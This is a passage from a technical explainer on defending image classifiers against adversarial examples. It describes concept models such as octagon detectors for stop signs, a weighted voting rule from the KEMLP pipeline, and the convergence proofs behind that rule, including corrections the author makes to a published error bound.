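# Defending classifiers against adversarial inputs with concept models and voting

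## What problem are concept models meant to solve?

An image classifier takes a picture and returns a label, such as "stop sign" or "cat". Today it is almost always a neural network, a program that learns from labelled examples. An adversarial example is an input that someone has changed, often slightly, to make the classifier mislabel it. Researchers found such inputs more than a decade ago, but neural networks are still much easier to fool than people.

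Concept models are one proposed defence against adversarial inputs. They run alongside the main model, which is the classifier that does the target task, and each predicts a simpler property of the same picture, such as whether it contains an octagon. An aggregation rule then combines all the outputs into one final answer. The hope is that an attacker who changes the main model's label will leave the octagon detector's output unchanged, and that the mismatch will reveal the attack. How much this helps depends on what attackers can do and on how well simpler defences already work.

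### Attacks and budgets

Researchers limit how much an attacker can change an input, because otherwise the attacker could replace a stop sign with a photograph of a cat, and "cat" would then be the right answer. *Solving adversarial examples requires solving exponential misalignment* (Salvatore, Fort and Ganguli, 2026) states the standard version of the problem. Given an input x with correct class c\*, the attacker looks for a perturbation δ that makes the classifier's most likely class for x + δ differ from c\*, while keeping the size of δ, written ‖δ‖ₚ, at or below a limit ε.

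The p specifies how the size of a change is measured, and the choice matters a lot. L-infinity is the largest change to any single value, L2 is the Euclidean length (the square root of the sum of the squared changes), and L0 is the number of pixels changed. CIFAR-10, a standard test set of small colour photographs in ten classes, has images of 32 by 32 pixels with three colour values per pixel, which makes 3,072 values, each on a scale from 0 to 255. The usual L-infinity budget is 8/255, so an attacker can change every value by up to eight levels, for example moving a red value of 120 anywhere from 112 to 128. The usual L2 budget is 0.5, with full brightness counted as 1. Shifting all 3,072 values by eight levels has an L2 length of about 1.74, well over that budget, but an attacker could stay within it by changing a single red value by 127 levels. An L0 budget of one pixel allows one pixel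 to go from black to white. That change has an L2 length of 1.73, nearly the same as shifting every value by eight levels, but the two changes differ greatly in L-infinity and L0.

Finding a good δ is mostly routine. The common method, projected gradient descent, starts from a random perturbation inside the budget. It computes which direction to move each pixel value to raise the classifier's loss (a number for how wrong the output is), then moves every value a small step that way. It trims whatever exceeds the budget and repeats. RobustBench, the standard public leaderboard for this problem, lists an undefended CIFAR-10 network whose accuracy falls from 94.78% on ordinary images to 0% under attack.

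An attacker who cannot edit the pixels in a car's camera can still put stickers on a road sign. In *Robust Physical-World Attacks on Deep Learning Visual Classification*, Eykholt, Evtimov and colleagues (2017) designed such stickers by optimising a single pattern against many pictures of the sign at different distances and angles. They confined the pattern to patches that look like graffiti and penalised colours that a printer cannot reproduce. With black and white stickers on a real stop sign, their classifier returned the wrong label they had chosen, such as Speed Limit 45, in every laboratory image and in 84.8% of video frames from a moving car.

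Those researchers had built the classifiers themselves. Commercial cars are harder to attack. *Revisiting Physical-World Adversarial Attack on Traffic Sign Recognition* (Wang, Xie and colleagues, 2024) tested published sign-hiding attacks on four vehicle models and found no effect in 28 of 30 combinations of sign, attack and car. The overall success rate was 6.67%, compared with an average of 51.6% in the original papers. One likely reason is that the cars remember a detected sign until they have passed it, so an attack has to work at every moment of the approach. Even so, some attacks worked 100% of the time against certain functions of certain cars.

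Other attacks are not limited by the pixel budgets. *Testing Robustness Against Unforeseen Adversaries* (Kang, Sun and colleagues, 2019) introduces a set of attacks that defenders are not meant to have trained on. These attacks add artificial fog, snowflakes or a striped texture called Gabor noise, alter the image in its compressed JPEG form, or warp it as if it were on rubber (the elastic attack). The attacker optimises each effect to cause an error, whereas natural corruptions such as fog, poor contrast and odd brightness occur without an attacker. Kang and colleagues found that random versions of their distortions barely affected classifiers, while a light optimised snowfall did more harm than a heavy random one.

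### What the attacker knows, and what the defender can claim

In *End-to-end Robustness for Sensing-Reasoning Machine Learning Pipelines*, Yang, Zhao and colleagues (2020) classify attackers by how much they know about the target model. A white-box attacker has the model's parameters, training data and learning algorithm, and can compute gradients directly. A black-box attacker has none of these, but can use a transfer attack or a query attack. In a transfer attack, the attacker trains or borrows a substitute model, finds adversarial inputs for it, and reuses them on the target. In a query attack, the attacker sends inputs to the target and learns from its outputs.

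An adaptive attack targets the whole defence, using knowledge of how it works. A competent white-box attack on a single classifier is often adaptive in this sense. A white-box attack on a pipeline may not be, because the attacker can know everything about the main model and still not attack a concept model such as an octagon detector. Robustness to a white-box attack on the main model alone therefore doesn't show that the whole pipeline is robust.

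Clean accuracy is the share of unmodified inputs that a model classifies correctly. Robust accuracy is the share that it still classifies correctly under a stated attack. In principle, it should be the share for which no perturbation succeeds, but nobody can search every possible perturbation, so researchers run strong attacks and count the inputs still classified correctly. Salvatore and colleagues point out that the result is only an upper bound on true robust accuracy, because someone may later find a better attack. For example, one defence on RobustBench had a robust accuracy of 71.28% under AutoAttack, the leaderboard's fixed set of four attacks, but this fell to 64.20% when evaluators added transfer attacks from the model the defence was based on.

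Certified accuracy is a lower bound on accuracy under attack. It is the share of inputs for which a proof guarantees the correct answer against every perturbation up to a stated size, so no later attack within that size can lower it. Randomized smoothing, which classifies many noisy copies of an input, is one way to get such a proof. Networks with these guarantees tend to be less accurate on clean inputs. One certified CIFAR-10 network on the leaderboard has a proven accuracy of 32.24%, very close to its 32.64% accuracy under attack, but its clean accuracy is only 44.73%.

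### Adversarial training and its two costs

The defence to beat is adversarial training, which means attacking the model while it learns and teaching it the right label for the attacked pictures. Bartoldson, Diffenderfer and colleagues (2024), in *Adversarial Robustness Limits via Scaling-Law and Human-Alignment Studies*, write it as a contest between two optimisers:

min over θ of the average of [ max over ‖δ‖∞ ≤ 8/255 of L(f_θ(x + δ), y) ]

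The attacker picks the δ that makes the loss L as large as possible, which is the inner maximum. The defender adjusts the network's parameters θ to minimize this worst-case loss, which is the outer minimum. A common method runs ten attack steps for every training update, so each update takes about nine times as much computation.

Adversarial training works, up to a point. In an April 2026 copy of the RobustBench leaderboard, the best CIFAR-10 model is one that Bartoldson and colleagues trained on 300 million synthetic images, with 73.71% robust and 93.68% clean accuracy. On CIFAR-100, which has a hundred classes, the best RobustBench model has 42.66% robust and 75.22% clean accuracy. For ImageNet, which has larger photographs and is tested at half the budget (4/255), *VanillaBench* (Bunzel, 2026) gives 62.12% and 78.80%. Bunzel also notes that the newest model on the leaderboard dates from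 2024. More recently, *Catastrophic Overfitting is Weight Drift the Training Loss Cannot See* (2026) reports 50.45% robust accuracy on CIFAR-10 for a small network trained with a fast, low-compute form of adversarial training.

More computing power alone looks like a poor solution. Bartoldson and colleagues fitted curves to their training runs and predicted that robust accuracy on CIFAR-10 would level off near 90%, and that reaching human-level performance would take roughly 3,000 years on 25,000 top-end processors. In their small study, people also scored about 90% on the attacked images, because some perturbations within the budget change what the picture shows. A perfect score is therefore the wrong target, but 74% is still far below 90%.

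The first drawback of defending a classifier is lower accuracy on clean inputs. Bunzel compared all 186 defended models on RobustBench with undefended ones. The CIFAR-10 models under the L-infinity budget averaged 12 percentage points below the best ordinary classifier. Some of that gap comes from older or weaker network designs, so it is fairer to compare each model with an ordinary network of the same or a closely related design. That gap was 7.6 points. On CIFAR-100, it was 17.5.

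The second drawback is that protection against one kind of attack carries over badly to others. In *Adapting to Evolving Adversaries with Regularized Continual Robust Training*, Dai, Cianfarani and colleagues (2025) trained a CIFAR-10 network against L2 attacks. It kept 69.7% accuracy under those attacks, 28.41% under L-infinity attacks and 2.08% under a spatial attack, which shifts pixels around instead of recolouring them. Adding a penalty on how far an attack moves the network's raw outputs raised accuracy under the spatial attack to 48.23%, with no spatial attacks in training. But in a wider comparison of ten models, none kept more than 8.4% accuracy when the attacker could pick the most effective of twelve attack types for each image.

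Stronger training against one attack can even make a classifier more vulnerable to others. When Kang and colleagues increased the strength of L-infinity training eightfold, the score against L-infinity attacks rose from 72.1 to 88.1, but the average score against their unforeseen attacks fell from 42.3 to 31.8. *Auto-ART* (2026), a literature synthesis and testing framework, cites a benchmark of 16 models and nine attacks in which worst-case accuracy fell below random guessing. The pattern is not limited to photographs. *Can Drift-Adaptive Malware Detectors Be Made Robust?* (2026) found that training a malware detector on edits to program files gave no protection against pixel-style perturbations.

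Training a classifier against one kind of attack can lower its accuracy on clean images and still leave it vulnerable to other attacks. *Knowledge Enhanced Machine Learning Pipeline against Diverse Adversarial Attacks* (Gürel, Qi and colleagues, 2021) reports both problems in a road-sign classifier. The original classifier had 100% accuracy on clean images and 5% under sticker attacks. After training against L-infinity perturbations with a budget of 16 levels, the figures were 87.5% and 50%. With a budget of 32 levels, they were 62.5% and 32.5%. Concept models are meant to defend against attacks not known in advance without greatly reducing accuracy on ordinary images.

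### An octagon and a vote

Gürel and colleagues explain their alternative with the example of a stop sign. The main model is a neural network that labels signs, and a second model detects whether the picture contains an octagon. The rule that a stop sign must be octagonal connects the two. This is a preventative rule, which means that if the class is present, the concept must be present. A permissive rule means that if the concept is present, the class is present, as when the word STOP identifies a stop sign. The final answer comes from a vote in which each model has a weight learned from data.

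A pipeline can only catch mistakes that contradict its rules. Suppose it has a rule that stop signs are octagonal, and an attacker gets the main model to label a rectangular speed limit sign "stop sign". The detector finds no octagon, so the label breaks the rule and loses support in the vote. The same rule doesn't help against the sticker attack, where the model labels a real stop sign "Speed Limit 45", because it only applies when the answer is "stop sign". Catching that error takes another rule, perhaps that speed limit signs are rectangular or that every octagonal sign is a stop sign.

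The approach assumes that several models are harder to fool consistently than one. Yang and colleagues argue that unless an attacker can corrupt all the models in a logically consistent way, there is a chance of spotting and correcting the corrupted ones. An ordinary ensemble, in which several models do the same task and average their outputs or vote, relies on a simpler version of this assumption, where the attacker tries to get the same wrong label from every member. With concept models, the attacker needs a coordinated set of different wrong outputs, such as "speed limit" from one model, "no octagon" from another and "rectangle" from a third, all from a single perturbation within one size limit. The highest-placed ordinary ensemble on RobustBench has 95.19% clean accuracy, better than any single model in the top ten, but its robust accuracy of 69.71% is four points behind the leader.

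Detectors for simple concepts may be no harder to fool than ordinary classifiers. Salvatore and colleagues found that the set of images a standard network confidently labels "cat" extends in about 3,060 of CIFAR-10's 3,072 dimensions, while natural pictures of a class vary in about 20. On their account, almost any picture therefore lies close to the "cat" region and to the region of every other class. This argument doesn't depend on how complex the class is, so an octagon detector that is itself a standard neural network would presumably have the same problem.

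Hardening every model in the same way may not help either. *Defense That Attacks* (2025) reports that adversarial examples made on one adversarially trained model cut the accuracy of ordinary models to 26.58%, and hurt other adversarially trained models even more. *Shared Vulnerabilities in Robustness-Optimized Defenses* (2026) finds that attacks transfer more strongly between defended systems whose hardened parts have similar sensitivities. Neither result is about a sign classifier paired with a shape detector, so they don't settle whether attacks would transfer between those two. But they suggest that concept models should be a different kind of model from the main classifier. Gürel and colleagues similarly suggest that the octagon detector could use traditional computer vision techniques.

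### Where the idea came from

Most of the defence's components existed before it did. Joint inference, which combines several models' predictions with known relations among them, was an established technique for extracting facts from text. By 2014 researchers had applied it to photographs, with rules such as "every dog is an animal". This work aimed for accuracy and did not consider attackers. In a related method, programmatic weak supervision, which dates from 2016 and 2017, people write many rough labelling rules and a statistical model combines their unreliable votes into training labels. Ensembles had already used voting for adversarial defence when Yang and colleagues applied logical rules to the problem in 2020. They mentioned a stop sign only in passing and ran their experiments on pictures of primates and on stock market news. Gürel and colleagues presented the full road-sign pipeline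 in 2021, and Ce Zhang and Bo Li were on both teams. The pipeline covered twelve types of sign, with detectors for features such as shape, colour and content.

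## How does a weighted vote combine the main model with the concept models?

Gürel and colleagues use a weighted sum to combine the models in their Knowledge Enhanced Machine Learning Pipeline (KEMLP). Each model adds or subtracts a fixed number of points, and the sign of the total determines the answer. They describe the rule for a yes-or-no question, such as whether a picture shows a stop sign, and treat problems with more classes as a simple extension.

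### Three kinds of model and three factors

The main model outputs 1 for "stop sign" and 0 for "no stop sign". A permissive model is a concept model with a rule like "if there is an octagon, this is a stop sign", and a preventative model is one with a rule like "if this is a stop sign, there is an octagon". Both kinds output 1 when they detect their concept ("fire") and 0 when they don't.

KEMLP's road-sign pipeline has one permissive and one preventative rule for each of its twelve sign types. All the preventative rules concern the sign's border. Six of the signs, including "yield" and "priority road", have a border that no other sign in the set shares, so their permissive rules use the border too. For example, an octagonal border is both necessary and sufficient for a stop sign, so it appears in both of that sign's rules, and KEMLP trains a separate network for each rule. The other six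 signs have only two borders between them, so their permissive rules use the sign's content instead, such as the digits 50 or an arrow.

KEMLP connects the models in a factor graph, which builds a probability from functions called factors, each involving only a few variables. Here the variables are the models' outputs and the final answer. Each factor links one model to the final answer and equals 1 or 0.

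| Model | The factor is 1 if | The factor is 0 if |
|---|---|---|
| Main model | the final answer matches the main model's output | they differ |
| Permissive model | the rule "concept, therefore class" holds | the detector fires and the answer is "no stop sign" |
| Preventative model | the rule "class, therefore concept" holds | the detector does not fire and the answer is "stop sign" |

As usual in logic, a rule holds whenever its "if" part is false. For example, when the permissive detector doesn't fire, its rule holds for either answer.

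Each factor has a weight, which sets how much it costs to break the rule. For each possible answer o, KEMLP adds up the weights of the factors that equal 1, adds a bias b for that answer, and turns the result into a probability:

P(o) ∝ exp( b_o + w\* f\* + Σ w_i f_i + Σ w_j f_j )

The asterisk marks the main model, i runs over the permissive models and j over the preventative ones. The sign ∝ means that KEMLP scales the two results so that they add up to 1. The final answer is the likelier of the two. Weights are necessary because the models can contradict each other. If the main model outputs "no stop sign" while the permissive octagon detector fires, no answer satisfies every factor, and the pipeline has to break the cheaper one. (Probability models built from weighted logical rules are known as Markov logic networks, and later versions of the defence use them in a more general form.)

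The formula becomes simpler when written as log-odds, the logarithm of the probability of "stop sign" divided by the probability of "no stop sign". A factor that has the same value for both answers cancels out, which leaves one line:

log-odds = b ± w\* + (weights of the permissive models that fire) − (weights of the preventative models that do not fire)

The main model's weight has a plus sign if its output is "stop sign" and a minus sign otherwise, and b is now the difference between the two biases. Permissive models can only vote for the class, and preventative models only against it. Log-odds of L correspond to a probability of 1/(1 + e^−L), so log-odds of 0 correspond to one half.

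With twelve classes, the same factors would give each class a score. When the permissive octagon detector fires, the eleven classes other than "stop sign" lose the weight of its rule, whereas when the preventative detector doesn't fire, only "stop sign" loses the weight of that detector's rule. So of the two rules, only the permissive one helps against the sticker attack.

### A worked example

Suppose the main model has a weight of 2, the two octagon detectors each have a weight of 3, and there is no bias. The table shows three attacks.

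| Picture | Main model | Permissive detector | Preventative detector | Log-odds | Probability of "stop sign" |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stop sign | fooled: −2 | fires: +3 | fires: 0 | +1 | 0.73 |
| Rectangular sign | fooled: +2 | does not fire: 0 | does not fire: −3 | −1 | 0.27 |
| Stop sign | fooled: −2 | fooled, does not fire: 0 | fires: 0 | −2 | 0.12 |

The pipeline corrects the main model in the first two rows but gets the third wrong. In that row, the preventative detector identifies the octagon but cannot add points for "stop sign". Conversely, if an attacker fools the main model and the preventative detector on a rectangular sign, the log-odds are +2 and the pipeline wrongly outputs "stop sign", even though the permissive detector is right.

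The attacker can succeed by fooling only the two detectors. If both miss the octagon on a real stop sign, the log-odds are 2 − 3 = −1, and the vote is wrong even though the main model is correct. In this example, the attacker must fool at least two of the three models, and any two are enough. The weighted vote therefore gives the same answers as a simple majority of three, as it would for any main weight between 0 and 3. If the main weight is above 3, the main model alone determines the result.

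### Where the weights come from

Gürel and colleagues describe the reliability of each concept model with two numbers. The truth rate, α, is how often the model votes when it should. For a permissive model this is the share of stop signs on which it fires, and for a preventative model it is the share of other signs on which it doesn't fire. The false rate, ε, is how often the model votes when it should not, which means firing on other signs (permissive) or failing to fire on stop signs (preventative). If the models make independent errors, these rates determine the best weight:

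w = log [ α(1 − ε) / ((1 − α)ε) ]

A truth rate of 0.9 and a false rate of 0.1 give log(0.81/0.01), which is log 81, or about 4.4.

The number 81 comes from Bayes' rule. A permissive octagon detector with these rates fires on 90% of stop signs and 10% of other signs, so the odds of a stop sign rise by a factor of 9 when it fires and fall by a factor of 9 when it doesn't. The log-odds formula has no term for a permissive model that doesn't fire, so that evidence goes into the bias, which subtracts log 9, about 2.2, for every picture. If the detector fires, its weight adds log 81, about 4.4, for a net effect of +2.2. For a preventative model, the bias adds 2.2, and the weight subtracts 4.4 if the detector doesn't fire.

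A permissive model that doesn't fire can therefore still count against the class, because it contributes to the bias. When a permissive and a preventative detector have the same rates, as in the worked example, their contributions to the bias cancel. The example can then also be read as giving the main model 2 points in either direction and each detector 1.5. In the third row of the table, the two detectors disagree and their points cancel, so the main model's vote determines the result.

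If the main model makes errors equally often on both classes, its best weight is log(p/(1 − p)), where p is its accuracy. An accuracy of 0.9 gives a weight of 2.2. An equally reliable detector gets twice that weight, because the main model's weight counts in both directions. A detector can therefore have a larger weight than the main model without being more reliable. The weights in the worked example correspond to a main model that is 88% accurate and detectors that are 82% accurate.

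These rates change under attack, so the best weights depend on how common attacks are. Gürel and colleagues show that a concept model's best weight is at least the value the formula gives when using the model's lowest truth rate and highest false rate across clean and attacked pictures. For example, a detector that still has a truth rate of 0.8 and a false rate of 0.1 under attack should have a weight of at least log 36, about 3.6. If half of all pictures are attacked, a main model that is right on every clean picture and wrong on every attacked one provides no information, so its best weight is 0.

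This rule is much older than adversarial examples. Berend and Kontorovich (2013), in *Consistency of weighted majority votes*, trace it to a 1982 result by Nitzan and Paroush. When experts answer a yes-or-no question with independent errors and both answers are equally likely beforehand, the rule with the fewest errors is a majority vote in which each expert's weight is the log-odds of being right. Statisticians also know it as naive Bayes, and it is "naive" because it assumes independence. (An algorithm in online learning, also called weighted majority, uses different weights because it makes weaker assumptions about the experts.)

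Berend and Kontorovich also consider accuracies that are only estimates, in which case an expert that has been right on every test case gets an infinite weight. For small samples, they analyse a cautious alternative that sets the weight to the measured accuracy minus one half. They point out that this version cannot take full advantage of a single excellent expert. That limit could help in a defence against attacks, because two 80% models with weights of 0.3 each could outvote even a perfect main model, which would have a weight of 0.5.

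### Training detectors to err on one side

A detector that is wrong equally often in both directions fits neither rule especially well. A permissive detector should almost never fire by mistake, even if it misses some octagons. A preventative detector should almost never miss an octagon, even if it sometimes fires on other shapes. Gürel and colleagues produce these tendencies by changing the training loss:

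loss = a × (average error on pictures with the concept) + b × (average error on pictures without it)

A permissive detector uses a b much larger than a, so false alarms are penalized heavily. A preventative detector uses an a much larger than b, so misses are penalized heavily. The paper's appendix says the second setting produces a high truth rate in exchange for some false rate. But by the definitions in the main text, a preventative detector that rarely misses an octagon has a low false rate and a lower truth rate.

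Suppose the biased loss produces a permissive detector that fires on 60% of stop signs and 1% of other signs. The odds of a stop sign rise by a factor of 60 when it fires and fall by a factor of only about 2.5 when it doesn't. The mirror-image preventative detector lowers the odds by a factor of 60 when it doesn't fire and raises them by about 2.5 when it does. Each detector therefore provides strong evidence in the direction its rule allows it to vote, and only weak evidence through the bias.

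The rules also limit the rates. The three speed limit signs in the set have the same border, so even a perfect border detector fires on all three. Its preventative rule can reject "Speed Limit 50" for an octagonal sign, but it can't distinguish 50 from 20 or 120.

### Learning the weights, and flipping the main model's output

KEMLP fits all the weights together on labelled pictures, choosing the values that make the correct labels most probable, rather than calculating each weight separately from measured rates. Because the log-odds are a weighted sum, this amounts to logistic regression with the models' outputs as inputs. Fitting the weights together partly corrects for models that make the same mistakes. If two detectors always gave the same output, naive Bayes would count their evidence twice, while logistic regression would split a single weight between them.

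A more flexible rule could learn a separate probability for every combination of outputs, but it would need far more data. In the road-sign pipeline, 17 yes-or-no detectors can produce 131,072 combinations, but there are only 14,880 training pictures. *SPOCC* (2019), which compares methods for combining classifiers when some are misleading, found that a full Bayesian rule of this kind overfitted because its parameter count grows exponentially with the number of classifiers. KEMLP needs only one weight per model, plus the bias.

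Fitting the weights on ordinary pictures doesn't work, because the main model is almost always right on them and gets a weight so large that the pipeline copies its output. A main model with 99.9% accuracy would have a weight of log 999, about 6.9. In the first row of the worked example, the log-odds would be −6.9 + 3 = −3.9, and the probability of "stop sign" would be 0.02 instead of 0.73.

The same problem arises beyond road signs, in votes among language models. *Beyond Majority Voting* (Ai, Pan and colleagues, 2025) derives the point at which one model outweighs all the others combined. By its formula, on a yes-or-no question, a model that is right at least 98.5% of the time outweighs three independent models that are each right 80% of the time, even when those three agree. This weighting is the best policy if the accuracies are correct, but an attacker can make the strongest model's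 accuracy collapse.

Gürel and colleagues therefore add artificial attacks to the training data. They randomly flip the main model's output in a chosen share of cases, which they call the adversarial ratio, and leave the other models' outputs unchanged. To predict these cases correctly, the fitting procedure has to give the concept models some weight. This step needs no real adversarial images.

The ratio strongly affects the main model's weight. Suppose the main model is perfect on clean data and every flip makes it wrong. On a yes-or-no question, a ratio of 0.2 gives it a weight of log 4, about 1.4. At 0.5 the weight is 0, and at 0.8 it is −1.4, so a "stop sign" output from the main model counts as evidence against a stop sign. The effect is weaker with more classes. With twelve classes and flips spread evenly over the eleven wrong labels, Ai and colleagues' formula gives a weight of about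 +1.0 even at a ratio of 0.8, because the correct label is still more common than any particular wrong one.

Gürel and colleagues tried eleven ratios from 0 to 1 and reported the best results for each group of attacks. They used 0.8 for pixel attacks and unforeseen attacks computed directly on the main model, 0.4 for stickers, and 0.2 for natural corruptions and black-box attacks. They also ran all 46 of their attacks and corruptions at a fixed ratio of 0.5, which is a fairer test because someone deploying the system would have to choose one ratio without knowing which attack was coming.

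A deeper problem is that the flips only affect the main model. During fitting, the concept models are as reliable under the artificial attacks as on clean pictures, and their weights are set accordingly. If a real attack also fools the octagon detectors, those weights are too high. The method therefore assumes in training that an attack on the main model leaves the concept models largely unharmed, which is what the defence is supposed to achieve.

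### Majority, unanimity and averaging

The models in an ordinary ensemble all choose from the same set of labels, so their votes can be combined without rules to translate them. *Certifying Joint Adversarial Robustness for Model Ensembles* (2020) defines three ways to combine such models: unanimity, majority and averaging. Concept models could use the same methods once a rule has turned a prediction such as "octagon" into a vote on "stop sign".

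*Evaluating and Improving the Robustness of Large Language Models* (2026) proves that a majority vote can't change within a given attack budget if more than half of the models individually keep the same answer throughout that budget. To change the vote, an attacker has to fool enough models with a single perturbation to break that majority. The guarantee doesn't apply once half or more of the models are vulnerable, and weights don't necessarily help then. In the experiments in *SPOCC*, weighted voting deteriorated when misleading classifiers outnumbered honest ones.

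Majority voting also ignores differences in accuracy. Ai and colleagues show that it is the best rule when all the models are equally accurate and make independent errors. When their accuracies differ, log-odds weights do better. *Calibrate, Don't Curate* (2026) finds that for models slightly better than chance, these weights improve the error bound in proportion to the variance of the models' accuracies.

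Weighting can also make the vote less accurate under attack. For example, if one model has 95% accuracy and four independent models have 60% each, a simple majority is right about 80% of the time. With log-odds weights, the strong model has a weight of 2.9 and the other four have a combined weight of 1.6, so the vote always follows the strong model and is right 95% of the time. But if an attacker fools the strong model on every picture, the weighted vote is never right, while the simple majority is still right 48% of the time. Weights based on clean accuracy give the most influence to the model that is most worth attacking. KEMLP's flipped outputs are a way to reduce that influence.

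Under a unanimity rule, the pipeline gives an answer only when all the models agree. An attacker would have to fool every model to force a wrong answer, but only one to prevent any answer. For a car approaching a stop sign, no answer may be nearly as bad as a wrong one. Unanimity also becomes impractical as models are added. Even without an attack, ten independent models that are each 95% accurate will all be right only about 60% of the time.

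Averaging uses the models' confidence as well as their answers, which is often an advantage when there are no attackers. Kittler, Hatef and colleagues (1998), in *On Combining Classifiers*, compared several combination rules and found that the sum rule, which adds the classifiers' probabilities, did best. They supported the finding with an analysis of how errors in probability estimates affect each rule.

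An attacker can also manipulate a model's confidence. Suppose two models give "stop sign" a probability of 0.6 and an attacked model gives it 0.01. The average is 0.40, so the combined answer is wrong even though two of the three models are right. Averaging logits, the raw scores that a network converts into probabilities, is riskier. One fooled model out of ten can move an average of probabilities by at most 0.1, but logits have no upper limit, so a single extreme score can outweigh any number of correct models.

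Experiments support this concern. *Voting based ensemble improves robustness of defensive models* (2020) reports that majority voting beat summing logits when the ensemble's members were already hardened against attack. *Robust Decision Aggregation with Adversarial Experts* (2024) tested ensembles of models with about 90% accuracy, some of them controlled by an adversary. Averaging worked well with a few adversarial models but much worse as their number grew, while majority voting stayed at around 96% accuracy.

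Like majority voting, KEMLP is protected against overconfident models because it only uses outputs of 0 or 1. A fooled main model that is 99.99% confident counts no more than one that is 51% confident, and no model can move the log-odds by more than its weight allows. But KEMLP also discards useful information on clean pictures, where a model's doubt is often a sign that it is wrong.

None of these rules can fully compensate for models that fail together. Turkmen, Buyukates and Bastopcu (2026), in *Don't Always Pick the Highest-Performing Model*, calculate the error that remains when an unlimited number of equally accurate models share a source of difficulty. If each model is 80% accurate and the underlying correlation is 0.5, their formula gives an error rate of about 12%, even with the best possible aggregation rule. With independent errors, the rate would fall to zero. They studied language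 models answering ordinary questions. In an attack on a road sign, the shared difficulty is the perturbation, which the attacker can design to affect as many models as possible.

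## When does the vote provably beat the main model alone?

Gürel and colleagues prove that, under certain assumptions, KEMLP's vote becomes almost perfectly accurate as the number of concept models grows. They also give a condition under which the vote beats the main model alone. For both results, they assume that the models make independent errors, and the condition requires more concept models per sign than the road-sign pipeline has.

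### Accuracy over a mix of clean and attacked pictures

The theorems are about weighted robust accuracy, which combines clean and robust accuracy according to how common attacks are:

weighted robust accuracy = π_a × (accuracy on attacked inputs) + π_b × (accuracy on clean inputs)

π_a is the share of inputs that come from an attacker, and π_b is the rest. The share can determine which of two models scores higher. The original road-sign classifier has 100% accuracy on clean pictures and 5% under sticker attacks, so it scores 52.5% if half the pictures have stickers. The version trained against perturbations of 16 levels has 87.5% clean accuracy and 50% under sticker attacks, so it scores 68.75%. But if only one picture in ten has stickers, the original classifier scores 90.5% and the trained version 83.75%. A pipeline could likewise beat its main model on this measure and still be worse on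 clean pictures.

The proofs treat clean and attacked pictures as two fixed collections. Within each collection, they assume that the models' errors are independent once the correct answer is known. Among attacked stop signs, for example, knowing that one detector missed the octagon must not help predict whether another detector will fail. An attack may still harm every model, for example by lowering every detector's truth rate from 0.9 to 0.6, as long as it doesn't make some pictures hard for all of them at once.

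The convergence theorem also assumes that the vote uses ideal weights, so that its probabilities match the true ones. If attacks change the concept models' truth and false rates, the pattern of outputs helps show whether a picture is under attack, and the ideal weight for one model depends on what the others output. KEMLP's weights are fixed, so in general they can't match the true probabilities exactly unless attacks change only the main model's accuracy.

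### Why independent votes add up

Suppose 100 independent voters are each right 60% of the time. On average 60 are right, with a typical deviation of about five. The majority is wrong only if the number who are right falls at least ten below average, which happens about 2% of the time. With 400 voters, the average is 240 and the typical deviation is about ten, so the number would have to fall at least 40 below average. That happens less than once in 10,000 votes. The majority is wrong less often with more voters because its average lead grows in proportion to the number of voters, while the random variation grows only with the square root of that number.

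*Majority Voting and the Condorcet's Jury Theorem* (2020) proves Condorcet's eighteenth-century jury theorem for classifiers. If independent classifiers are each right with the same probability p, and p is above one half, the majority's accuracy rises towards 100% as their number grows. *Odds Law* (Aksu, 2026) bounds the error explicitly. With n such classifiers, the majority is wrong with probability at most exp(−2n(p − ½)²). If p is below one half, the majority of a large group is almost always wrong.

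Gürel and colleagues apply the same reasoning to a weighted vote. Their analysis centres on the margin, which is the log-odds in favour of the correct answer. The vote is right when the margin is positive. A lemma gives a lower bound, μ, on the average margin by adding up a contribution from each model. For example, a detector with a truth rate of 0.9 and a false rate of 0.1 moves the log-odds by 2.2, in the right direction 90% of the time and in the wrong direction 10% of the time, so it adds about 1.76 to the average margin.

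The guaranteed contribution is smaller for a detector that attacks affect, because the lemma combines the least favourable of its clean and attacked rates. If one permissive and one preventative detector both have these rates on clean pictures, and an attack lowers their truth rates to 0.5, the pair's guaranteed contribution falls from 3.5 to 0.02. If the truth rates fall to 0.4, the guaranteed contribution is negative, even though each detector still votes four times as often when it should as when it shouldn't.

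The convergence theorem turns the average margin into a bound on accuracy:

weighted robust accuracy ≥ 1 − average of exp(−2μ² / v²)

The average covers both possible answers and both clean and attacked inputs. The term v² is the sum of the squares of the largest change each model can make to the margin. As concept models are added, μ, v² and μ²/v² all grow roughly in proportion to their number, so the bound on the error shrinks exponentially.

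As printed, the theorem only requires the concept models' part of μ to be positive. But its proof works only if all of μ is positive, including the main model's part, which is negative under a successful attack. For a main model with 99% accuracy on clean pictures and 5% under attack, the lemma puts this part at about −4.5. Offsetting that takes three of the detectors that contribute 1.76 each. The −4.5 is very pessimistic, because it comes from the main model's extreme accuracies. If half the pictures are attacked, the main model's ideal weight is only 0.08, so it could barely affect the vote. If the main model is perfect on clean pictures but fallible under attack, the lemma puts its part at minus infinity, and the theorem gives no guarantee however many detectors are added.

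### The case of identical detectors

A corollary covers a simpler setting that avoids this problem. There are n permissive and n preventative detectors, all with the same truth rate α and false rate ε on both clean and attacked pictures. The main model is right on every clean picture and wrong on every attacked one, and the two answers are equally common. The proof also requires half the pictures to be attacked, a condition missing from the corollary's statement. Under these assumptions, the main model's ideal weight is 0.

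On a stop sign, an average of αn permissive detectors fire and vote for the right answer, while an average of εn preventative detectors don't fire and vote against it. With enough detectors, the vote is almost always right if α is greater than ε. A permissive detector that fires on only 30% of stop signs is good enough if it fires on 10% of other signs.

Gürel and colleagues state that the error is at most exp(−2n(α − ε)²), but the exponent is off by a factor of two. Under the bounded-differences inequality, which their proof uses, a sum of independent terms falls t or more below its average with probability at most exp(−2t²/v²). Here t is the average lead, n(α − ε). They set v² to n, but there are 2n detectors and each can change the lead by one, so v² should be 2n. The correct bound on the error is exp(−n(α − ε)²).

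With α = 0.6, ε = 0.4 and 100 detectors of each kind, direct calculation gives a true error of about 0.0017, or 0.0022 if a coin flip settles ties. The printed bound of 0.0003 is below the true error, so it is wrong. The corrected bound is 0.018, which the general convergence theorem also gives once the main model's terms drop out. The correction doubles the number of detectors needed to guarantee any given error rate, but the error still goes to zero as n grows.

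The last step of the proof makes a smaller mistake by overlooking ties. Its conclusion is that right votes outnumber wrong votes more than half the time when α is greater than ε. But with one detector of each kind and the same rates as before, right votes lead only 36% of the time, wrong votes lead 16% of the time, and the rest are ties. If a coin flip settles the ties, the vote is right 60% of the time, which still beats the main model's 50%.

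### How many detectors the guarantee needs

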